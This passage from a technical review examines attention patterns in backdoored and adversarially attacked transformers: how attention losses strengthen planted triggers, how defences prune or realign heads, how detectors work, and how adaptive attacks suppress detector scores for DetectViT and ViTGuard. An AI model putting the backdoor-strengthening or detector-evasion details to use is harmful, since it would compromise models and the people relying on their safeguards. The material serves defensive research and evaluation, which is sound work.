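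The benefit was largest in clean-label attacks, in which the attacker adds triggers only to texts that already have the target label. This adds no wrong labels that an inspection could find, but the model learns the trigger less readily because the rest of the text also predicts the label. The table gives attack success rates for BERT on film reviews when 1% of the training texts contain the trigger.

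| Trigger | Ordinary training | With the attention loss |
|---|---|---|
| A rare word | 21.8% | 100% |
| A fixed sentence | 57.6% | 100% |
| A biblical writing style | 38.4% | 49.1% |
| A particular sentence structure | 36.1% | 43.9% |

Accuracy on clean reviews stayed between 88% and 92%. Lyu also varied the share of attention that the chosen heads had to place on a rare-word trigger. The success rate rose with this share and was high once the share exceeded about 60%. Applying the loss to a single layer worked less well, with success rates from 27% to 81% depending on the layer.

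These experiments are better evidence of causation than the pruning test because increasing attention to the trigger made the backdoor stronger. The extra attention helps a model learn a backdoor from few examples, but it isn't always necessary. When the attacker could also change labels, the rare-word attack succeeded 99.9% of the time without the attention loss.

AttenTD performed poorly when Lyu ran it on models trained with the loss, despite their extreme attention. Its accuracy was 0.50 for seven kinds of attack and 0.67 for the other three. Each attack was tested on only 12 models, half of them clean, so 0.67 means eight correct answers. Lyu attributes the failures to the word list, which didn't contain the more complex or unusual triggers. The attention check can't detect attention drifting towards a word that the search never inserts. He expects that a method for reconstructing triggers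 from abnormal attention would detect these models.

The loss also made little difference to how well ONION worked, a defence that deletes words that make a text less fluent. With changed labels, ONION cut the success of the rare-word attack to 14.3% without the loss and 15.5% with it. The trigger was equally conspicuous in both cases, regardless of the model's attention.

Finding the trigger is also the bottleneck for text-generating models. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a "double triangle" attention pattern that appears when a prompt contains the trigger, and treats it as one of three signs of a backdoor. Its scanner still has to recover the trigger by sampling text from the model, which may reproduce memorised training examples. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tried this sampling step on a model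 with a backdoor about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 samples was related to the backdoor, and that sample would not have activated it.

### Removing heads and spreading attention

A defender can also try to remove a backdoor without finding the trigger. Zhao, Xu and Yuan (2024), in *Defense against Backdoor Attack on Pre-trained Language Models*, consider a user who downloads a poisoned BERT and has only clean texts for fine-tuning. Their method, PURE, chooses which heads to remove by the variance of the attention from CLS:

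Var = Σ_j (a_j − 1/n)² / (n − 1)

Here a_j is the weight on token j. The variance is 0 when attention is split evenly and 1/n when one token has all of it, so a high variance means highly concentrated attention.

In a test model with 12 heads per layer, the trigger "bb" received more than 90% of CLS's attention in five heads of the last layer. Zhao and colleagues found that the attention of such heads often had low variance on clean text. One head's variance was below 0.0005 on clean texts and above 0.0035 on poisoned ones, out of a maximum of 0.0039. A variance of 0.0005 is possible even when one token receives about a third of the attention, so these heads didn't necessarily spread their attention evenly on clean text, but it was far less concentrated than under attack.

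PURE therefore removes the heads with the least concentrated attention, one at a time, until accuracy on clean validation texts falls below 85%. This can't remove every captured head. One of the five had high variance on clean text, where it attended mostly to "bad", but switched to "bb" when the trigger appeared.

For that reason, PURE then fine-tunes the pruned model with a penalty on concentrated attention:

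L = L_C + μ Σ_ℓ λ_ℓ Σ_h ‖A_h^ℓ[CLS]‖₂

L_C is the classification loss, and the last term is the length of each head's CLS row, treated as a vector. The length is 1 when one token has all the weight and 1/√n when n tokens share it equally. For the four-word review it is 0.82, compared with 0.5 for equal weights. The factor μ sets the overall strength of the penalty, and λ_ℓ makes it stronger in layers whose remaining heads have low variance.

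The table gives the label flip rate, the share of negative reviews that BERT classifies as positive after the attacker adds the trigger. The attacker and the user both trained on SST-2, which is the hardest case for the defence. The last column shows the rate for an unpoisoned model, because rewriting a review can change its predicted label even without a backdoor.

| Attack | No defence | Pruning only | Penalty only | PURE | Unpoisoned model |
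|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words, ordinary poisoning | 100% | 46.5% | 14.3% | 14.6% | 8.3% |
| Rare words, RIPPLe | 100% | 25.7% | 11.4% | 10.5% | 8.3% |
| Rare words, layer-wise poisoning | 100% | 97.8% | 100% | 71.1% | 8.3% |
| Sentence structure | 41.7% | 35.6% | 40.1% | 34.5% | 25.5% |
| Biblical style | 35.4% | 27.4% | 34.0% | 29.5% | 17.8% |

RIPPLe is designed to survive fine-tuning, and layer-wise poisoning plants the backdoor throughout the network for the same purpose. PURE almost eliminates the first two backdoors and lowers clean accuracy by about one point. The penalty alone is nearly enough to do this, which supports the idea that these triggers need concentrated attention. However, neither pruning nor the penalty works alone against layer-wise poisoning, and together they still leave a flip rate of 71%.

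Zhao and colleagues don't compare PURE's variance rule with removing heads at random, so their results don't show that the rule picks the right heads. A very strong penalty can also push attention so close to an even split that the model loses evidence it needs. Clean accuracy then falls, and the flip rate can rise again.

PURE has little effect on sentence-structure and style triggers, although part of these triggers' apparent success comes from rewriting the text to add them. In *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2025) explain that such triggers spread attention across many tokens, leaving no single token for heads to drift towards. They look for heads that behave alike, because when a trigger appears, many heads in a poisoned model attend to the same parts of the text. This removes the kind of redundancy that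 protected Varre and colleagues' small classifiers.

In backdoored versions of Llama2-7B, a text-generating model, some attention heads became more similar to each other when the input contained the trigger. With a sentence-structure trigger, the 99th percentile of cosine similarity between pairs of heads rose from 0.89 on clean inputs to 0.97 on triggered ones. With a rare-word trigger, it rose from 0.91 to 0.99. Comparing heads can therefore reveal some triggers that a check for attention concentrated on one token would miss.

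The defence marks a head as suspicious if its attention closely resembles another head's and the model's error is sensitive to its output. It then trains the suspicious heads to match the average attention of the safe ones. Finally, it fine-tunes the model on clean texts, with a lower learning rate for the suspicious heads so that the backdoor doesn't return. For BERT on sentiment classification, this lowered the success rate of the sentence-structure attack from 94.2% to 15.7%, compared with 35.3% for PURE. The gap was smaller against the rare-word attack, which succeeded 11.2% of the time with this defence and 17.0% with PURE.

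Aligning the heads weakened the backdoor more than fine-tuning did. In the rare-word case, the attack still succeeded 53.4% of the time after fine-tuning alone, compared with 18.4% after alignment alone. But alignment also reduced clean accuracy from 92.7% to 83.4%, and fine-tuning was needed to restore it to 91.1%. Forcing attention into a safer pattern evidently removed some useful information along with the backdoor.

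The method can identify the suspicious heads only after the model receives a triggered input. Jin, Li and colleagues propose monitoring every input and repairing the model when its heads become unusually alike, so an attack may succeed at least once before the repair. *Pruning and Malicious Injection* (2025) describes an attack that replaces a model's least important head with a malicious one, without retraining. A backdoor confined to one head would not need to make many heads alike.

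### Why planted triggers are an easier case

Attention analysis works better on planted triggers than on natural weaknesses partly because the attacker trains the model on many otherwise unrelated texts that contain the same trigger and always have the same label. The easiest way for the model to fit these texts is to react to the trigger and ignore the context, which favours a strong and repeated attention pattern. An ordinary classifier's weak spots vary from text to text, and exploiting one may barely change the attention, as when Hsieh and colleagues replaced "enjoyed" with "jammed".

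Researchers who plant a backdoor also know what to look for. Lyu and colleagues could insert the true trigger, remove it and compare the attention patterns. Their attacks succeeded close to 100% of the time, which made the effect easy to see. Without the trigger, the poisoned models' attention looked normal. Attention was a less reliable sign of a planted backdoor when the trigger was a style or sentence structure instead of a fixed word, and many natural weaknesses are at least as diffuse as those triggers.

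Finally, researchers can compare a backdoored model with one trained on the same task without the poisoned examples. A prompt-injection detector that over-relies on the word "ignore" has no equivalent clean model, because it learned this reliance from the same examples that taught it to recognise real attacks.

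## Detecting adversarial inputs from attention patterns

Detecting an attack is a different problem from predicting which classifiers are easy to attack. A detector can look for a shift in attention, but a prediction has to rely on clean inputs, and the attention of Lyu's backdoored classifiers looked normal on clean inputs. A detector's success is therefore not evidence that skewed attention on clean inputs is a sign of vulnerability.

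Most attention-based detectors check one input at a time, whereas AttenTD searches a whole model for a trigger. The two basic scores for per-input detectors are the detection rate, the share of attacked inputs flagged, and the false alarm rate, the share of clean inputs flagged. The AUC combines the two rates over all possible alarm thresholds, and random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

Attention is worth using for detection only if it reveals attacks that simpler signals miss. The simplest signal is the classifier's confidence. Many attacks stop as soon as the label flips, which tends to leave confidence in the new label low, and a detector could flag such inputs without using the model's internals.

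### Which heads a text needs

In *Input-specific Attention Subnetworks for Adversarial Detection*, Biju, Sriram and colleagues (2022) ask which of BERT's attention heads a prediction depends on. They attach a gate with an adjustable value between 0 and 1 to each of the 144 heads. For each text, they train only the gates for ten rounds, with the model's own predicted label as the target. They then turn off all heads except those whose gates rose fastest. For most texts, 20 to 40 heads are enough to reproduce the label.

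The detector receives 161 numbers per text. Of these, 144 come from the gates and 13 from extra classifiers attached to the earlier layers. The other four come from reversing the gates in the middle layers, so that active heads turn off and inactive ones turn on, and running the text again. The idea is that an attack exploits a fragile combination of heads, so disturbing that combination should change the label more often for an attacked text than for a normal one.

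A small neural network learns from examples to distinguish adversarial text from original text. Biju and colleagues attacked BERT on ten datasets with eleven methods, from character swaps to TextFooler, and collected 5,686 successful attacks. They used 70% of the data for training and 20% for testing. The detector's accuracy ranged from 72.6% on MNLI to 91.8% on the news dataset AG News.

The abstract puts the average gain over earlier detectors at more than 7.5%, and the main text puts it at 7.45%. But the published scores give an average gain of 8.2 percentage points over the best rival on each dataset, ranging from 1.3 points on IMDB to 16.2 on AG News. The comparison somewhat favors the network, because it had trained on examples of all eleven attacks. FreeLB, the strongest rival on six of the datasets, is a method for training robust models and wasn't designed as a detector.

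Tests of each group of features show where the accuracy comes from. These are averages over the ten datasets:

| Features | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Gates only | 76.5% |
| Reversed gates only | 62.9% |
| Earlier layers only | 60.0% |
| All three | 83.3% |
| Best earlier method on each dataset | 75.1% |

The gates are clearly the most useful part, but they don't measure skew, because a head can stay on whether it spreads its attention or puts it all on one word. In plots of the gates, texts grouped mainly by the label BERT had given them, and attacked texts were only moderately separated from normal texts with the same label. None of the methods used for comparison relied on output confidence alone, so the results don't show how much the heads add beyond that confidence.

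### Attention weighted by gradients

Sabir, Babar and Abuadbba (2023) present a second text detector, which uses attention weights directly, in *Interpretability and Transparency-Driven Detection and Transformation of Textual Adversarial Examples (IT-DT)*. They later renamed their framework Alert-ME. The detector multiplies each attention weight by its gradient, discards negative products, averages over heads and sums over layers. This resembles the attribution method of Hao and colleagues, except that it takes the gradient only at full attention.

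Sabir and colleagues summarise the results for each text with statistics such as the maximum, variance and entropy. They do the same for the gradients alone, for each word's frequency in the training data, and for the frequencies of words with unusually high attention. They then train boosted decision trees on these summaries. The data included about 116,000 attacked texts, produced by six attacks on BERT and RoBERTa across four datasets.

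Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on clean and attacked texts, ranged from 86% to 96%. The paper's text gives false alarm rates of 0.6% to 5%, but the full results include 7.6% for RoBERTa on IMDB. The published miss rates are also misleading. For RoBERTa on AG News, the stated rate of 13.6% is 100% minus the balanced accuracy, so it averages the errors on clean and attacked texts. The detector flagged only 1.5% of the clean texts, so it must have missed about 26% of the attacked ones.

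Sabir and colleagues compared their detector with WDR, an output-based detector that measures how changing words in the text affects the classifier's raw scores. Their detector did better in 53 of 56 combinations of dataset, model and attack. Against attacks on BERT, its average accuracy was 93.2%, compared with 68.8% for WDR.

Combining features from inside the model with word frequencies can improve detection a lot over output scores alone. It is less clear that the attention weights are responsible, because attackers often substitute rare words, which frequency alone can reveal. Sabir and colleagues also measured the gap between clean and attacked texts in standard deviations. In six of eight cases, the gap was larger on maps of gradients alone than on maps of attention multiplied by gradients. For RoBERTa on Yelp, it was 4.1 with gradients alone and 2.2 with the product.

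Large gradients may be a sign of low confidence. Near the boundary between two labels, small internal changes can change the probabilities a lot, and an attack that stops as soon as the label flips leaves its text close to that boundary. The detector may therefore partly measure confidence, using more computation than a direct measurement would need.

### Attention drift in images

Lemarchant and colleagues looked for signs of adversarial inputs in image classifiers. They compared the attention distances for each image with the average for clean images, and also tried the classifier's output entropy and the image's frequency content as alternatives. They tested these methods on 10,000 ImageNet photographs, using two kinds of Vision Transformer and three standard attacks that make small changes across the whole image.

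Lemarchant and colleagues measured the overlap between clean and attacked images with a coefficient that is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for completely separate ones. The summary of attention distances had an overlap of 0.97 even for the largest changes. They then picked the single head that reacted most. The table shows that head's overlap in one of the models, which had 81.4% accuracy on clean images.

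| Attack | Largest change per pixel | Accuracy under attack | Overlap in the best head |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, many small steps | 0.3% of the brightness range | 20.5% | 1.00 |
| PGD | 1% | 6.5% | 0.99 |
| FGSM, one large step | 3.1% | 8.9% | 0.97 |
| FGSM | 6.2% | 10.6% | 0.85 |

The attention distances reflected how much an attack changed the image, not how much it damaged the prediction. The most effective attack in the table barely changed them, and the least effective of the last three was the easiest to detect. The output entropy and frequency measures showed the same pattern, though Lemarchant and colleagues found them more promising than attention. Entropy worked noticeably better on one model than on the other, but using it alone would still produce many false alarms or miss many attacks.

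### Comparing an image with its reconstruction

Attention varies widely between clean images, so their average is a poor reference. *ViTGuard* (Sun, Nwodo and colleagues, 2024) instead compares each image with a repaired copy of itself. A separate network hides a random half of the patches and fills them in from the rest. It trains only on clean images, so it tends to replace an attacker's changes with more ordinary content, while clean images stay nearly the same.

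The classifier then processes both versions, and the detector calculates

d(x, x′) = ‖attn(x) − attn(x′)‖₂

where x is the image, x′ is its reconstruction, and attn is the CLS row of the attention rollout. A distance above a chosen threshold raises an alarm. A second detector compares the CLS vectors in the same way, without using attention weights.

Sun and colleagues tested nine attacks on two models and three datasets of small images. The attention detector's AUC exceeded 0.9 in all but one of the 54 combinations. They didn't train the detector on attacked images, but they did use some to choose its layer, picking the one that worked best against FGSM. This was the last layer for two of the datasets and the second layer for the third.

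They also applied simpler measures to the same reconstructions, so this is the clearest test of what attention adds. The table gives AUCs for one model on Tiny-ImageNet. For output probabilities, it shows the better of two versions.

| Attack | Attention | CLS vector | Output probabilities | Pixel differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| CW, which looks for a very small change | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.63 |
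| Patch-Fool | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| SGM, transferred from a convolutional network | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.74 | 0.88 |
| TR, transferred from another transformer | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.93 |

Attention is most useful against Patch-Fool, as expected for an attack that can alter the attention pattern directly. Output probabilities did as well as attention against CW, and the CLS vector matched or beat attention against the four attacks that change the whole image. A defender worried mainly about stickers therefore has good reason to monitor attention, but the CLS vector might work better against faint changes to the whole image.

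These results don't contradict those of Lemarchant and colleagues. ViTGuard has a separate reference for every image, and most of the whole-image attacks it was tested on could change pixels by up to 3% or 6% of the brightness range. Only the largest changes in the earlier study reached that size. The one AUC below 0.9 came from CW, the attack designed to keep its changes small.

The attention detector's performance also depended on the type of classifier. Its AUC over four attacks ranged from 0.84 to 0.97 on DeiT, but only from 0.69 to 0.79 on CaiT. The CLS-vector detector had an AUC of at least 0.90 on both. CaiT introduces the CLS token only in its last layers, so the detector has less CLS attention to compare. Reconstruction also adds 2.4 milliseconds per image, while classification itself takes 0.2 milliseconds.

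### A detector that reads the result of attention

Wu, Pan and colleagues (2025) state in *PROTEGO* that their detector's AUC exceeds 0.95 on all six attacks they tested, but their detailed results from three image models include scores of 0.92 and 0.93, both for the same model. The only rival method with published scores, which measures how an image's internal vector relates to its nearest neighbours, scored between 0.62 and 0.90.

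Protego detects attacks by passing the vector that the transformer produces for classification through a single linear layer trained on clean and attacked images. Attention helps produce that vector, but the detector doesn't use the attention weights. Its scores therefore show that the attack leaves traces in the model, but they don't show that attention maps reveal those traces. The classifier also computes its labels from this kind of vector, so the detector may have learned something close to output confidence. Wu and colleagues don't compare the detector with output confidence.

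They also describe subtracting the features of a clean image from those of its attacked copy. A deployed detector couldn't do this because it would receive only one of the two images. If the published scores depend on that step, they overstate how well the detector would work in practice.

### Heads that agree too much or differ too much

The strongest case for attention comes from backdoored image models. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DetectViT*, compare heads with one another, using the attention that each head gives from CLS to the image patches. They calculate two scores in every layer and keep the highest value of each:

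- the average cosine similarity between pairs of heads, which rises when a visible patch draws all of them to the same place
- the variance of entropy across heads, which rises when a faint trigger covering the whole image makes some heads spread their attention and others concentrate it

The alarm threshold is three standard deviations above the average for a small set of clean images, usually 128, which can come from an unrelated dataset. The detector needs neither the trigger nor the training data. The table compares it with the best label-based method and with one method based on internal vectors. Each cell gives the detection rate, then the false alarm rate.

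| Backdoor | DetectViT | PatchProc, from labels | BackdoorIDS, from internal vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadViT | 100% / 1.6% | 90.6% / 18.4% | 80.8% / 9.7% |
| TrojViT | 90.8% / 5.9% | 87.6% / 21.4% | 5.0% / 10.8% |
| BadCLIP | 100% / 0.2% | 87.0% / 26.8% | 93.2% / 16.9% |
| BadVision | 96.0% / 3.0% | – | 96.0% / 16.0% |

PatchProc has no score for BadVision because that attack targets a model that writes captions instead of assigning labels. BackdoorIDS fails on TrojViT because the backdoor is in the final classification layer, so the vectors that reach this layer look normal. TrojViT's trigger can still be detected from attention, with few false alarms and hardly any extra computation.

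The two scores detect different triggers. Similarity between heads detected none of the BadVision images, while the variance of entropy detected 96%. Averaging over heads could have hidden that signal.

The thresholds produced more false alarms than theory predicts. If clean scores followed a bell curve, each threshold would wrongly flag fewer than 0.15% of clean images. The actual false alarm rate for TrojViT was 5.9% with thresholds set on 128 photographs of plants and animals, and 20.3% with thresholds set on 64 photographs of food. A defender would need to check the rate on images like those the system will receive.

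### Prompt injection in generative models

*Attention Tracker* (Hung, Ko and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to language models that generate text. When such a model summarises an email that contains a hidden command, for example, some heads shift attention from the original instructions to that command. Attention Tracker selects heads that show this shift, measures how much attention the last token gives to the original instructions, and raises an alarm if the value is low.

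Detecting prompt injection this way depends on a boundary between trusted instructions and other text, which an ordinary classifier's input doesn't have. The developer wrote the instructions and knows where they end, so any loss of attention to them is easy to interpret. In a spam filter, the sender writes the whole message, so it has no trusted part that attention should stay on. Success against prompt injection therefore doesn't imply that the same measure would detect a substituted word in a spam email.

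### Attacks the detector hasn't met

A detector trained on known attacks may detect only those attacks. Biju and colleagues tested this by leaving some attack types out of training. Averaged over the ten datasets, accuracy on the omitted types was 76.5% when the detector was trained on three quarters of the types, 69.0% with half, and 61.5% with a quarter.

They report that the detector still beat existing methods on most datasets when trained on three quarters of the attack types, though their scores show this on only five of ten. They attribute the decline in accuracy to fewer training examples, since accuracy across all attack types fell by about as much. But the detector still beat earlier methods on most tasks when trained on only 40% of the examples from all the attacks, which suggests that variety matters as well as quantity.

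Sabir and colleagues report 87% accuracy on one attack that their detector wasn't trained on, but that figure is for their whole system, which also tries to repair suspicious texts and refers difficult ones to a person. Referring a text to a person counts as a success even if the system's final label is wrong. The detection rate on the new attack could therefore be considerably lower than 87%.

ViTGuard has an advantage here because it trains on clean images, so every attack in its tests except FGSM was new to it. Wu and colleagues say Protego withstands unseen and adaptive attacks, but they report no tests of either.

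### Adaptive attacks

An attacker who knows about a detector can try to fool the classifier and avoid the alarm at the same time. Sun and colleagues built such an attack against ViTGuard, assuming full knowledge of the classifier, the reconstruction network and both detectors. Having to avoid detection made the attack weaker. With no detector in place, it fooled the classifier on 55.8% of CIFAR-100 images and 42.4% of Tiny-ImageNet images, while the ordinary CW attack left almost all images misclassified.

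With the detectors' false alarm rate set at 1%, 24.3% and 11.6% of the attacks fooled the classifier without raising an alarm. These were 44% and 27% of the attacks that would have succeeded without a detector. At a 5% false alarm rate, the undetected successes fell to 6.7% and 5.6% of all attacks. A detector that misses up to 44% of successful attacks at a 1% false alarm rate is only a partial defence, although Sun and colleagues conclude that the adaptive attack failed.

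They also point out that random masking makes attacks harder, because the reconstruction changes each time. Randomness can make a defence look stronger than it is if the attack doesn't account for it properly. One adaptive attack is useful evidence, but a determined attacker might find a stronger one.

Huang and colleagues assumed a stronger attacker, which suits the backdoor setting. This attacker knew both of DetectViT's scores and could train the backdoored model to keep them normal. The table shows the results of this attack.

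| Backdoor | Scores kept down | Detection rate | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadCLIP | None | 100% | 100% |
| | Both | 0.3% | 14.9% |
| BadVision | None | 96% | 99% |
| | Variance of entropy | 0% | 35% |
| | Both | 0% | 11% |

Huang and colleagues infer that an attacker can't remove the signals without destroying the attack. But an attacker wants to succeed without raising an alarm. For BadVision, undetected successes were at most 4% of attempts before the adaptation and 35% after it. For BadCLIP, they rose from zero to about 15%. Although the adapted backdoors were much weaker, they were more useful against a model that DetectViT protects.

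Avoiding detection was harder with BadViT. Suppressing both scores left the detection rate at 100% and reduced the model's accuracy on clean images from 83% to 41%, a drop any buyer would notice. The TrojViT results didn't change because the attacker's penalty had no effect on a backdoor in the final layer. TrojViT might still avoid detection if the attacker used a different method.

### Attacks on the attention map itself

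Some attackers may want to change the attention map as well as the label. The 2026 conference paper *Manipulating the Mind's Eye*, by Zheng, Li and Liu, introduces A-SAGE, an attack that aims to do both by making small changes to a whole image. It spreads the model's attention more evenly and moves the relevance in an explanation map from the object to the background. The explanation method traces a prediction back through the network rather than relying on attention weights alone.

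After the attack, the explanation maps had almost nothing in common with the originals, and their cosine similarities clustered around zero. The attacked images also fooled models that Zheng and colleagues hadn't used to create them. Images made with CaiT-S fooled ViT-B 79.4% of the time and the convolutional network ResNet-50 49.7% of the time. But the success rate depended heavily on the starting model, and images made with ViT-B fooled other models only 17% to 51% of the time.

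Attacks that also changed the attention maps succeeded more often. An attack aimed only at the label fooled other transformers 76.0% of the time on average. Adding the attention goal raised this to 79.9%, and adding both goals raised it to 83.0%. With ViTGuard and DetectViT, by contrast, the attacker had to keep internal patterns close to normal, and the attack lost much of its strength.

Zheng and colleagues didn't test any detector, so A-SAGE's effect on detection rates is unknown. A-SAGE spreads attention out, which would probably be a problem for a rule that looks for attention concentrated on one patch. A method like ViTGuard might detect A-SAGE more easily than an ordinary attack, because it measures changes in the attention map and A-SAGE causes a large one, provided that the reconstruction undoes that change.

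The more immediate risk is to a person who uses the map to check a decision. In one example, a model mistook an espresso for eggnog, and its map highlighted the pale froth, which makes the mistake look reasonable. Zheng and colleagues call this "explanation whitewashing". Their evidence that the false maps look convincing is a set of selected images, not a test with human reviewers.

### When most alarms are false

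Even a detector that no attacker tries to evade can be hard to use if attacks are rare. Suppose it detects 95% of attacked inputs, raises a false alarm on 5% of clean ones, and meets one attack in every 1,000 inputs. Out of 100,000 inputs, 100 are attacks and 95 of these raise an alarm. So do 5% of the 99,900 clean inputs, which is 4,995. The share of alarms that are correct is

95 / (95 + 4,995) = 1.9%

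Published tests usually contain a far higher proportion of attacks than this. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, 5% of the test images carried a trigger. The table shows how the share of alarms that are correct depends on the proportion of inputs that are attacks. The detection rate for Sabir and colleagues is calculated from their balanced accuracy and false alarm rate.

| Detector and test | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Correct alarms, 1 attack in 20 | Correct alarms, 1 attack in 1,000 |
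|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 95% | 5% | 50% | 1.9% |
| Huang and colleagues, TrojViT | 90.8% | 5.9% | 45% | 1.5% |
| Sabir and colleagues, RoBERTa on Yelp | 93.4% | 0.6% | 89% | 13% |
| Huang and colleagues, BadCLIP | 100% | 0.17% | 97% | 37% |

If one input in 1,000 is an attack, a detector that catches 95% of attacks would need a false alarm rate below 0.1% for half of its alarms to be correct. An AUC doesn't show whether a detector can achieve this, because it averages over all thresholds, including many that nobody would use. The detection rate at a very low false alarm rate is more informative, but measuring it takes thousands of clean inputs.

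A false alarm rate of 5% may be acceptable if an alarm only triggers a second check that takes little effort, such as running a slower classifier. In the example, the detector narrows 100,000 inputs to 5,090 and raises the share of attacks among them from 0.1% to 1.9%. Blocking every flagged message, or sending each one to a person, would be much harder to justify.

The 95% detection rate is also per attempt, and attackers can often try again. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of escaping detection, 14 attempts would give an attacker a better than even chance of getting at least one input past the detector. Real attempts aren't independent. Repeated alarms from one sender could also reveal the attack, but only if the system keeps track of them.

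## Whether changing the attention pattern changes robustness

Models with different attention patterns usually differ in other ways, so comparing them can't show that skew makes a classifier vulnerable to attack. A better test is to change the attention in one classifier and attack it before and after. If skew causes the vulnerability, reducing the skew should raise robust accuracy. Few experiments do exactly this. The tests of entropy-based regularisation, sigmoid attention and training against token overfocusing all changed how attention was spread, but none included adversarial attacks.

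Most methods that researchers have tested under attack aim to reduce sensitivity, meaning how far the attention or the output moves when the input changes, rather than skew. These methods can leave skew unchanged or even increase it.

### Equal skew, different sensitivity

The local Lipschitz constant measures sensitivity directly. For attention weights A(x) on an input x, it is

L(x) = max_ξ ‖A(x + ξ) − A(x)‖ / ‖ξ‖

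where ξ is a change to the input, usually a small one. A constant of 2 means that the attention can move up to twice as far as the input does.

Entropy doesn't determine this constant. Suppose two heads process "funny, tender, clever, gripping" and both give the words scores of 0, 1, 0 and 3, so their entropy is the same. If an attacker shifts one number in the vector for "gripping" by t, its score becomes 3 + t in the first head and 3 + 10t in the second, which has larger query and key matrices.

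| Shift t | Weight of "gripping", first head | Weight of "gripping", second head |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| −0.1 | 0.79 | 0.61 |
| −0.3 | 0.76 | 0.17 |

Both heads start with an entropy of 0.67 nats, but the second is ten times as sensitive to a very small shift.

Heavy concentration can make attention steadier. When a token has 99% of the weight, a small change in its score moves that weight only about 4% as much as it would at 50%. But a concentrated head loses protection against changes in the dominant token's value vector, because its output follows that vector almost exactly.

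How much spreading attention helps depends on how many tokens the attacker can change. With the attention weights held fixed, an attacker who can shift every token's value by up to 0.1 can move the output by 0.1 however the weights are spread, because they sum to 1. If the attacker can change only one token, the output can move by 0.1 times the largest weight, which is 0.081 in the skewed review and 0.025 under equal weights. Spreading attention should therefore help more against a swapped word or a sticker than against faint changes to a whole image.

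### ProTransformer: an average that outliers move less

Hou, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *ProTransformer*, start from a fact about averages. A head's output is the point z that minimises the weighted sum of squared distances to the value vectors,

Σ_j a_j ‖v_j − z‖²

where a_j is the attention weight of token j and v_j its value. Squaring gives distant values a strong pull, so an attacker can move the output a long way by giving one token an unusual value. In BERT, attacks on IMDB reviews did tend to move the altered words' values farther from the head's original output.

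ProTransformer replaces the squared distance with a penalty that stops growing beyond a distance γ. It begins with the ordinary output z and gives each token a factor

w_j = max(1/‖v_j − z‖ − 1/γ, 0)

The method then computes a new average with weights a_j w_j, rescaled to sum to 1, and repeats the process, normally three times. Tokens whose values are far from the current average count for less, and those farther away than γ get no weight. The method needs no retraining, but it raises BERT's running time from 6.1 to 14.3 milliseconds.

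The four-word example shows that this should work when the attention weights start out equal, but not when they are heavily skewed toward "slow". With equal weights, "funny, tender, clever, slow" has an output of +0.5. The three positive words are 0.5 away from it and "slow" is 1.5 away. With γ at 4, their factors are 1.75 and 0.42, and one step raises the output to +0.85. With the original skewed weights, the output starts at −0.62. "Slow" is then only 0.38 away and the positive words are 1.62 away, so the method treats the positive words as the outliers, and one step lowers the output to −0.93.

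In this example the method helps only if the attacker's word has less than half of the attention, so it would make a successful capture worse. For the evenly weighted review, it makes the average more robust but also slightly more skewed, if the factors count as part of the weights. The share of "slow" falls from 0.25 to 0.07, and entropy drops from 1.39 to 1.28 nats.

On AG News, a four-topic news classification task, ProTransformer raised BERT's accuracy under TextFooler from 19.7% to 39.2%. ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, improved from 20.6% to 48.9%, and RoBERTa from 13.0% to 24.4%. Adversarial training alone raised BERT's accuracy to 42.1%, and adding ProTransformer raised it to 56.8%.

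The image results look stronger. On CIFAR-10, a Vision Transformer's accuracy under seven steps of PGD, with changes of up to 4/255 of the brightness range, rose from 1.8% to 48.1%, while clean accuracy barely changed. But PGD has to follow gradients through the new layers, where the factors change steeply near the average and become zero beyond γ. Hou and colleagues tested image classifiers only with PGD and the simpler FGSM, and an attack designed around those steep and flat regions might lower accuracy further. The text attacks don't have this problem because they search for words without needing smooth gradients.

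ProTransformer shows that changing how a head combines values can improve robustness without changing the attention weights a_j within that layer. Later layers may assign attention differently because they receive different vectors, but the main results do not include a measure of skew.

### ART: penalising sensitivity during training

Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *ART*, add a penalty on sensitivity to the training loss. For each attention layer they define a large table S of upper bounds,

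|∂Z_if / ∂X_jg| ≤ S_ifjg

Here Z_if is number f in the output for token i, and X_jg is number g in the input vector of token j. The loss is

(1 − λ) L_C + λ Σ S_ifjg

where L_C is the usual classification loss, and the sum covers every entry in every layer.

The bounds cover changes in the values as well as in the attention weights, so training can easily lower the penalty by shrinking the value matrices. Halving a layer's value matrix halves every bound in that layer but leaves its attention weights as skewed as before. Bouri and colleagues report large reductions in sensitivity but do not measure entropy or any other form of skew.

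The table shows percent accuracy on IMDB for both methods. The TextBugger attack mixes misspellings with word swaps. Each study ran its own attacks, so each method should be compared with the BERT classifier from the same study.

| Classifier | Clean reviews | TextFooler | TextBugger |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, tested by Hou and colleagues | 92.3 | 11.8 | 11.3 |
| BERT with ProTransformer | 93.5 | 22.1 | 44.6 |
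| BERT, tested by Bouri and colleagues | 92.1 | 10.3 | 5.3 |
| BERT with ART | 91.9 | 85.3 | 78.3 |

Accuracy under TextFooler is much higher with ART than with plain BERT, but the best earlier defence had already reached 84.4%. ART improved on earlier work much more on QNLI, where the classifier decides whether a sentence answers a question. It kept 64.5% accuracy under TextFooler, compared with 27.6% for the best rival and 5.8% for plain BERT. Training with ART took 4.52 minutes per pass through the IMDB data, almost the same as ordinary training, while one form of adversarial training took 49.53 minutes.

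The appendix gives clean accuracies above 99% on IMDB for most settings of λ, far above the 91.9% in the main results, with no explanation for the difference. The image tests are also weak, because they used only FGSM and two steps of PGD, with changes of up to 8/255. On CIFAR-10, ART raised a small Vision Transformer's accuracy under PGD from 22.4% to 48.3%. The 22.4% without ART shows how weak the attack was, since seven steps of PGD at the same limit left the undefended model in the ProTransformer tests with 0.3%.

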